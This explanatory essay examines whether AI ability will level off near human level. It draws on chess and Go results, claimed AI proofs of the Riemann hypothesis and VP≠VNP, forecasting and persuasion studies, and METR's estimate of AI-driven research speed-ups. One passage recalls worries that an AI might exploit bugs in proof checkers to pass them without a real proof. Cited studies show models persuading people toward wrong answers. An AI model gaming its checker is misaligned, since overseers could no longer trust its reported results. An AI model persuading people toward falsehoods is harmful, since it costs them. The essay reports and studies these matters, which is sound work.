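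One reader of the guide doubted that greater numbers help much. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, and today's much larger population hasn't produced Newtons in proportion. By this reader's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, because scientists can't keep up with most of what others publish. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy problems run out. The first graphene experiments were simple and won a Nobel Prize, and each later one was harder. AI copies that share memories could keep up with the literature, but they would still face the harder problems.

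Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually create the others, for example if a very fast mind spent what felt like centuries designing a better one.

### The first species to build a civilisation

Bostrom's view that humans are roughly the least intelligent animals able to build a civilisation depends on our having started soon after we became clever enough. Our ancestors' intelligence increased over millions of years. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and everything from writing to computers followed within about 500 generations, too few for natural selection to redesign the brain. So if people did start soon after they became clever enough, we are still near the minimum intelligence needed. It would be a strange coincidence if that minimum were also close to the maximum possible.

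The weak point of this argument is the claim that it happened "soon". Our species is about 300,000 years old, and people with brains much like ours lived without farming for most of that time. Farming then appeared independently in several regions after the last ice age. Perhaps our ancestors had long been intelligent enough to farm but the climate prevented it, in which case we may be well above the minimum.

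Human brains probably stopped growing for reasons that have little to do with the limits of thought. Bigger heads make birth more dangerous, and the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, but engineers building AI don't face either problem.

### Learning from human text

Language models might still level off near human ability, because they learn by predicting what people wrote. A model that perfectly predicted the moves of weak chess players would play weakly. Even if it could work out a better move, its training would teach it to give the one a weak player would choose.

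Predicting text can take more ability than writing it, as Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). One of his examples is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, whereas the model has to predict the results from the earlier pages. In a simpler case, a writer can choose the prime numbers 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633 = 89 × 97". To predict what follows the equals sign, a model has to factor 8,633, which is harder than multiplying. Training therefore rewards skills the writer didn't need, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will acquire them.

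A model can also outperform its teachers because the teachers don't all make the same mistakes. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models on records of online chess games between players below a chosen rating. The models saw only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. One model trained on players rated up to 1,000 and another trained on players rated up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500.

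They did this only when the researchers strongly weighted their choices toward the most probable move. Suppose players find the best move 40% of the time and make each of three different mistakes 20% of the time. A model that copies those frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most common move plays it every time. The researchers controlled the weighting with a temperature, *T*, by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the model copies the players' frequencies. At *T* = 0.25 the best move's share rises from 40% to 84%.

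Combining people's judgements can produce a better player than any of them, but it can't reliably correct mistakes that most of them make, because the model learns those too. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't exceed that rating, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its data.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning removes this ceiling wherever a computer can check the result. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely, without anyone having to know the solution in advance.

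DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was an early example of ability above the best humans. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how it started with random moves and played only against itself. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program looked ahead from them and usually found better ones. Training then made the network's suggestions more like the search results, so the next search started with better suggestions. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

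The researchers also trained the same kind of network on the games of human experts. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. In Go, at least, learning by imitating experts limited how well the network played.

The method needs a reliable checker and some early success. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts can learn from that attempt, but a model that never solves it gets no reward. Self-play avoids this difficulty because the opponent is always equally strong. Mathematics has no such opponent, but it has excellent checkers, such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

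### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains the hypothesis in terms of prime numbers. Suppose each whole number *x* above 1 had an independent chance of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. We would then expect about 78,630 primes up to a million, about 130 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this gap never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count to, which for a million is 1,000.

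Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the ones before, but the code might still have defined the hypothesis wrongly or relied on a bug in Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out these possibilities within a day. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)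 also reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Several checkers were necessary because AI has become good at finding bugs in them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls worries that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner's checker, con-leche, accepted Alpöge's proof, and it comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof if the usual axioms of set theory are sound. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version less than 1/200 as long. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein) reports that this version also passed all the checks.

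VP ≠ VNP concerns two similar formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each formula adds or subtracts about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut gives the determinant in several thousand steps, but nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method exists if we can only add and multiply, meaning that the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that in more than forty years, nobody had proved a lower limit above roughly *m*² log *m* steps for a table with *m* rows. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of the full conjecture, and less than four hours later OpenAI released another that took a different route. The better-known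 P versus NP problem remains open. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that this problem is about ordinary computers, which can find shortcuts in more ways than by adding and multiplying.

Lean verified all 73,000 lines of Anthropic's proof. Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the code matches the one in the accompanying paper, so people have to compare the two. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes research on an earlier OpenAI result on fluid flow, whose Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. In such a case the theorem is still proved, but the paper may not reliably explain why it is true.

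The two results also differ in how much people contributed. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and guided it towards the right setting for the Riemann proof. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, wonders how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power, and suspects some of both. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model found the proof, wrote the paper and produced the Lean code, and that Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. The VP ≠ VNP result is therefore better evidence of what AI can do alone.

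### Diagnosis

Researchers can test an AI on medical cases whose diagnosis doctors have already established, although medicine has no equivalent of Lean. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a Microsoft study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

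The physicians did worse on the very hard cases than on the others, but the AI did not. Breadth of knowledge would explain this well, since a generalist may never have seen a disease that appears many times in the AI's training data. A generalist would often send such a patient to a specialist, so the study doesn't show that the AI is better than the best doctor for each case. The cases were also simulations, with no patient to examine.

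Part of the advantage may come from organisation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) first described MAI-DxO as a single language model playing a panel of five doctors. One doctor kept a list of possible diagnoses, for example, and another argued against the leading one. This resembles Bostrom's collective form on a very small scale.

### Better thinking or more of it

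Speed and breadth alone could account for all of this. In 2015 Yoshua Bengio described a future in which computers were only as smart as people but had quick access to far more knowledge. He argued, in a passage Brundage quotes, that this would be "very different from the super-intelligence notion".

Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* offers some evidence for this reading of the mathematics. Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs, two found with AI and three by people, into 35 fields. The Riemann proof was the broadest, with steps spread over the equivalent of 12 fields and 29% of the links between steps joining different fields. Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess moves, and notes that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof.

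Zador, who isn't a mathematician, acknowledges that the map is rough. A computer sorted the files largely by their names. The Lean code also had to include proofs of published results that a paper would just cite, which may make the argument look broader than it is. A high share of links between fields isn't evidence against insight. Zador reports that in March the mathematician Terence Tao thought such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Finding the right connection among millions of useless ones may be much of what people mean by insight.

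Others think the AI had better ideas, not just more of them. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of Claude pulling far ahead near the end. At one point the argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a sum of length *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge thought would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) quotes Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, who judged the work on VP ≠ VNP to be far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the Riemann proof to AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which at first baffled professional commentators.

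Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP is only 70 pages long, so it didn't succeed by making an argument too long for a person to write. But a short proof can still result from an enormous search. It would help to know whether the ideas seem like ones a good mathematician could have had with more time. It is too early to tell for the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's 265-page explanation, still a draft in late November, relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas.

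If AI is mainly faster and broader than people, it should make the most progress on problems whose pieces are already in the literature but haven't been combined. If its ideas are also better, it should make progress even where those pieces don't yet exist. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything we can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself.

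## Arguments for a ceiling near human ability

Machines may think faster and more broadly than people, but Kelly expects every dimension of intelligence to have a limit because, as far as science knows, no physical quantity is infinite. He asks why that limit should be far above us, when we might already be at it or only a little below it.

But a limit on intelligence could be far above human ability. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, pointed out that nothing can go faster than light, yet machines can still be very fast by human standards. (Light is about 25 million times as fast as the best sprinter.) Even Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who finds the arguments for superintelligence "somewhat silly", agreed with Koch in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence* that no physical law caps intelligence at our level. Anyone who argues for a ceiling near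 our level needs a reason specific to humans.

### Universal explainers

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, bases his argument on the idea of a universal computer. Given enough time and memory, such a machine can combine a small set of basic operations to do anything another computer can do. He argues that brains are universal in this sense, so people can think anything an AGI can think, limited only by speed and memory, and technology can make up for shortfalls in both.

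The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality might be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Deutsch argues that if we lack something no computer could supply, part of the world is inexplicable, which he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

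The second half of this answer needs more argument. Chimps can't understand quantum theory, and nothing about that is supernatural, so there could be explanations that only some minds can grasp. Deutsch thinks people differ from chimps because we made a jump to universality, after which we can understand any explanation. But we have no way to check this because, as one participant in the discussion noted, we couldn't think of an idea that was beyond human thought.

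Even if Deutsch is right, minds may not be equally capable. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (morningstar-daemon, 2025) objects that universality doesn't make them so, any more than it makes a pocket computer equal to a supercomputer. Errors also matter, since someone who makes an average of one mistake in every 1,000 steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one. Checking the work helps but takes more time.

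The proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates both sides. A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years to read its 17 million lines of code. The later version is less than 1/200 as long and would take about two weeks. A better explanation can therefore bring an idea within human reach, as Deutsch would expect. But a mathematician who can follow the proof might still have been unable to find it.

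People can also read every line of something without understanding it. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, argues that we can write 500 variables in a notebook but can relate only about seven of them at a time, so we may miss a pattern that involves them all. Deutsch's remedy is to add hardware to the brain, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in his interview *David Deutsch*, doubts that this would be easy. Until someone does it, AI can have an advantage that people could share only in principle.

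Patel also mentions a survey in which 21% to 24% of American adults couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asks whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replies that, apart from people with brain damage, they are held back by their knowledge, their culture and what they want to learn. Patel answers that identical twins who grew up apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that genes matter a lot. Deutsch suspects that the scores are similar because of some unidentified factor in how adults treat children. Patel's explanation is simpler, but the case against a ceiling doesn't depend on which of them is right. If universal explainers can differ as much as a quantum physicist and someone who can't read a licence, an AI could be just as far ahead of the physicist.

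### Brains and civilisation

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet argued that a brain's ability depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. Children who grow up without human company don't acquire language, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few intellectual challenges. Most of our problem-solving ability lies in civilisation's books, tools and institutions, so improving one brain does little, as speeding up one conveyor belt doesn't speed up a factory. Chollet thought that if brains were what mattered, people with extremely high IQs would already have extraordinary power over the world.

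Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He thinks exceptional people are a poor guide to what better brains could do, because they are small variations on the human design. Their brains aren't 100 times larger than ours or 10,000 times faster, and they can't have complicated new machinery that other people lack. If a new ability needed ten genes and half the population had each one, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the genes for the sake of the ability.

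Yudkowsky asks why Chollet's argument doesn't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimps, since chimps also have bodies and live in an environment. Starting from only the rules, AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations. This is a good counterexample to any general law that one system can't outdo what civilisation has learned, although Go, unlike medicine, can be simulated perfectly.

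Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists, on the ground that no method works best on every problem. Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this use of the no-free-lunch theorem. Yudkowsky's reply is more useful, because it shows how one method can be more general than another in a world with patterns. Suppose we have to predict the tosses of a coin that may be biased. One program always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular coin. Another uses a rule by Laplace, which gives heads a chance of

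(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

after *M* heads and *N* tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about 67%. Laplace's rule adapts to any bias, so it is more general than the first program. But if the tosses repeat heads, tails, tails for ever, the rule never gets beyond giving heads about a one-third chance, whereas a person soon predicts every toss. Nothing in this sequence of better predictors suggests that it ends with people.

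Chollet's point about bottlenecks is stronger. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, and guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster. If the rest of the work took as long as before, thinking must have originally taken about 98% of the time for progress to speed up that much. That seems high for a field where researchers wait weeks or months for a large model to train, though Yudkowsky expects the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments.

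In the essay, Chollet allowed that civilisation may eventually build artificial brains more intelligent than any one person, so he did not put the ceiling on ability at human level. He denied that such a brain could then quickly design a better one by itself.

In a more recent post, which Towell quotes, Chollet comes closer to arguing for a ceiling. He calls intelligence a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that a mind can get only so much understanding from a given amount of experience. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where eventually there is little left to gain. According to Towell, Chollet thinks people are already close to that point, and that tools can give us most of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect recall.

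This would be a true ceiling, but only on learning from little experience. A mind at that limit could still know far more and think far faster than we do. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median player on ARC-AGI-3, so typical human play isn't the most efficient possible. That doesn't refute Chollet, because Astra had learned from much more data than any person, which lowers its score on his ratio. Towell's own objection is that evolution selected us for solving only certain kinds of problem, so we may be close to the best possible at those and poor at others, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

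### Why clever people haven't made others cleverer

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gives a simpler reason for doubt in a *New Yorker* essay quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that many people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, but none of them has been able to raise someone else's from 70 to 100, which should be easier than creating a mind smarter than their own. If intelligence were enough to produce more intelligence, we might expect to see some sign of it among people.

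Hoel shares Chiang's scepticism about superintelligence but doesn't "really buy" this argument. One problem is that brains are very hard to alter. Cegłowski jokes that he can't become the world's best neurosurgeon by finding the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery and repeatedly operating on it. AI developers, by contrast, can change a model, test it, and go back to the old version if the new one is worse. People have also already made machines that are better than they are at particular things, such as Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess although the engineers who built it couldn't have.

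Hoel bases his own case on evolution. We can describe an organism that survives heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiplies faster than any other bacteria and hunts better than a pack of orcas, but nobody could build one. Whatever makes an organism fitter in one environment tends to make it less fit in others. Hoel, like Kelly, expects the same trade-offs in minds. He calls this a "no free lunch principle" and means it as a broad lesson from biology and engineering that doesn't depend on the no free lunch theorem.

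Hoel is probably right that no mind can be perfect at everything, but trade-offs limit a design only when it is already close to the best possible. A modern phone is a better calculator, camera and map than most of the separate devices people owned in 1980, because none of those devices was near the limit. One of Hoel's readers similarly points out that trade-offs don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Hoel first published the essay in 2017 and has since added that single systems now do well at many tasks. He came to expect AI equal to humans in his lifetime, but still didn't expect superintelligence.

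### Forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with AI, a claim that experiments can test.

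oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that this is true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. In chess, people with computers beat computers alone for some years, but by about 2013 the human partner had nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about chess. They think it is unusual because speed matters so much in it, and that there are few real-world tasks where AI can leave people far behind. In many others, they say, the outcome is partly random, and people are already close to the smallest error anyone could achieve. Their two examples are forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

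Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance *p* and someone forecasts *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part is irreducible error, which no forecaster can avoid. If an event's true chance is 70%, this error is 0.21. Someone who forecasts 60% can expect a score of 0.22, and someone who forecasts 50% can expect 0.25. So if people are usually within ten percentage points of the true chance, even a perfect forecaster could beat them only slightly.

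However, a person's score gives only the sum of the two parts. The true chance also depends on what a forecaster can know, because an election that looks like a coin toss from the polls may be less uncertain to someone who has read every local newspaper. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason to expect the limit to be at human level. In 1980, observers might have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with unusually good records. Teams and better ways of combining forecasts then brought further gains. The AI Futures Project still concedes that forecasting was a good example for Narayanan and Kapoor to choose, since there may not be much room left for improvement.

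ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well people and AI models predict events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for a group of superforecasters, adjusted for question difficulty. The best AI model in its results, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. If the models' scores kept improving at a constant rate, they would match the superforecasters' in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

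These year-old results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but today's leading models are far stronger than GPT-4.5. Parity wouldn't refute the prediction, which rules out only a meaningful lead over trained people and teams. If the models level off at a score of about 0.08, that will be good evidence of a ceiling close to the best human groups, but if they reach 0.05, the superforecasters were never near the ceiling. Even a clear lead on ForecastBench would need a closer look before it counted against the prediction, because many of the questions are about prices and other statistics, not politics.

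### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that participants in many persuasion tests had nothing at stake. In one, people only had to say whether they believed a claim. In another, they could give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do anyway.

That criticism applies to Salvi and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those details, it was about as persuasive as the humans. The participants only had to report their opinions.

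*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 participants in which being misled could cost people money. Quiz takers were paid for correct answers, while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a right or wrong answer. Claude succeeded more often than the human persuaders, who could also earn a bonus, both when arguing for right answers and when arguing for wrong ones. People it steered towards wrong answers earned less money.

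This counts somewhat against the prediction, but it isn't a fair test. The human persuaders were untrained participants. The quiz takers lost small sums because they believed something false, not because anyone persuaded them to do something they knew would harm them. A skilled con artist would be a better standard, though researchers can't ethically ask anyone to cheat people out of their savings.

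A much larger study suggests that speed may matter here. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, which a machine can produce faster than any person. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

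### Ceilings in games and weather

For some tasks we know where the ceiling is, and in draughts the best human was close to it. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a game of English draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their program Chinook can no longer lose. Marion Tinsley, whose last games against Chinook were all draws, had lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years. No machine could do much better than draw with a player like that.

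In the 1920s José Raúl Capablanca, then world chess champion, worried that the best players would soon draw almost every game, and he proposed a larger board with extra pieces. Masters rarely beat one another, and he took this as a sign that little was left to discover. By 2020 the best program's rating was 676 points above the highest any human had reached, which on the Elo formula gives the program an expected score of 98% against that player. Narayanan and Kapoor could be making a similar mistake about forecasters.

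Weather forecasting has a different kind of ceiling, because small errors in measuring today's conditions grow. Suppose errors double every two days, a temperature reading is off by 0.1 degrees, and a forecast is useless once it's off by 3 degrees. The error reaches that size after almost five doublings, or about ten days. Instruments twice as accurate would extend the forecast by only two days, and extending it by ten would take instruments 32 times as accurate. Meteorologists generally put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks.

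More intelligence can't remove this limit without better measurements, but there can be room for improvement below it. In 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of the measures its developers compared. An unaided person can hardly predict the weather beyond tomorrow, and people get close to the limit only with satellites and computers. The limit for weather is therefore far above unaided human ability.

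### Problems that may be hard for every mind

Mathematics may set limits that apply to all minds. In the 3-SAT problem, we have to make *n* yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. If no method were much faster than this, even a superintelligence couldn't solve every large case.

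The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a precise version of that pessimism. According to the hypothesis, the number of steps for the hardest cases must grow at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic published its own refutation. To see how much such a result could matter, suppose a method needed 2^(√*n*) steps. With 400 choices, it would take about a million steps instead of the 10^120 needed to try every combination. (This is an invented running time, and a real method can be slow in practice even if its steps grow slowly.)

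For years, researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard. They had good reasons to believe it, but it was wrong, so a widely assumed limit on what minds can do may not be real. Other limits are real, such as the one that the proof of VP ≠ VNP established four weeks later: no mind can compute the permanent quickly using only addition and multiplication.

No one knows whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer is no, as most experts believe, no method will solve every case of 3-SAT quickly. But this limit would apply to people and machines alike, so it gives no reason to expect machines to stop at our level.

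The difficulty of computing exact solutions also matters less because few practical tasks require the best answer in the hardest case. Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and says that many cases would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, and ordinary programs routinely find routes within a few per cent of the shortest. A delivery company gains from a route that is 2% shorter than its rival's, even if neither route is the shortest possible.

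### When ability isn't enough

Kelly also argues that progress requires experiments as well as intelligence. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism." Nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything ever written about them, because the existing data are insufficient and new experiments on living cells take time. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about some particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the processes they model only because they leave something out.

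A more intelligent researcher could choose better experiments, but the time each experiment takes would still limit progress. Suppose each trial of a new drug takes five years, and researchers run one trial at a time. If they pick a working drug 10% of the time, they will need ten trials on average, or 50 years. A better mind that picks correctly 50% of the time will need ten years on average, and a perfect one will still need five. In this example, greater intelligence can make progress at most ten times as fast. The researchers could also run several trials at once, but that takes money rather than intelligence.

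Resistance from other people and animals can also limit what an intelligent agent achieves. Cegłowski points out that Stephen Hawking, despite his greater intelligence, couldn't have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus and largely failed because the birds scattered. These cases show that a clever mind can fail at a particular task on one occasion, but they are weaker evidence about the long run, since people now decide where most large animals can live.

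Even a whole species can be intelligent but achieve little. Deutsch believes that prehistoric people could think as well as we can, and that they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures punished new ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise attribute our power to knowledge and technology, since our biology has hardly changed. They recommend asking how much power an AI has, meaning its ability to change its environment, instead of how intelligent it is. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on that power "are (and should be) external" to the AI, so it can't remove them just by improving its own design.

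Some of those limits, such as the time a cell takes to divide, will hold whatever anyone does, but others depend on people's choices. A company can refuse to give an AI access to its bank account and later change its mind, and oliviahelens points out that an AI could hire people to do what it can't do itself.

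## Why human level can still matter in practice

Human level could matter in practice even if it is an ordinary point on every scale of ability, just as 1.2 metres is an ordinary height but matters to a child if it is the minimum for a roller coaster. An AI that reached human level might take people's jobs, speed up AI research or do work that nobody could check. These consequences needn't all begin at the same level of ability.

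### Replacing workers

An employer compares costs as well as skill. Suppose a person does a task correctly for $60, while an AI costs $2 and gets it right 80% of the time. If someone can check each result for $15, and a person redoes the wrong ones, the average cost is $2 + $15 + 0.2 × $60 = $29. The employer saves money by using the AI, even though it is clearly worse at the task than the person. If checking costs $50, the average rises to $64, and the employer should keep the person.

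If the AI's work isn't checked, the decision depends on how much a mistake costs. If a mistake costs $1,000, the AI has to be right at least 94.2% of the time to be cheaper than the person. At $100,000, it has to be right more than 99.94% of the time. People make mistakes too, which lowers both figures. Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* quotes Narayanan, who thinks the cost of errors explains much of where AI agents work well. He got more use out of tools that research a subject and write a report than out of agents that shop online. A reader can catch a mistake in a report before acting on it, but a wrong purchase has already cost money.

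Most jobs also consist of many tasks. In a recent note, Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but that these companies still need engineers and release new features only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task.

AI could put many people out of work while it is still well below human level. If it takes over 80% of what a team of ten does, and customers want no more than before, two people can do the rest. Replacing those two takes an AI that can do everything the job requires, including the tasks it is worst at.

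### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that is better than people at designing machines. But AI could speed up its own development well before that, by helping human researchers. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking this possibility. METR has since investigated how much AI has already sped up its own development.

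METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how it relates to what AI can do in the wider world. METR also guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If both figures are right, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

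Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment from Anthropic but acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

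The main published evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Comparing speeds also assumes that a point represents the same gain in capability at both ends of the index, which depends on the curve Anthropic fits to the scores. So the public figures make some acceleration likely, but the case for a full doubling depends heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

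The exact size of the speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its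 July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra argues that doubling the overall rate of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Suppose progress used to come half from more computing power and half from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' speed. To make discoveries three times as fast with the same experiments, researchers have to work nine times as fast. Cotra settles on about ten times, partly because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

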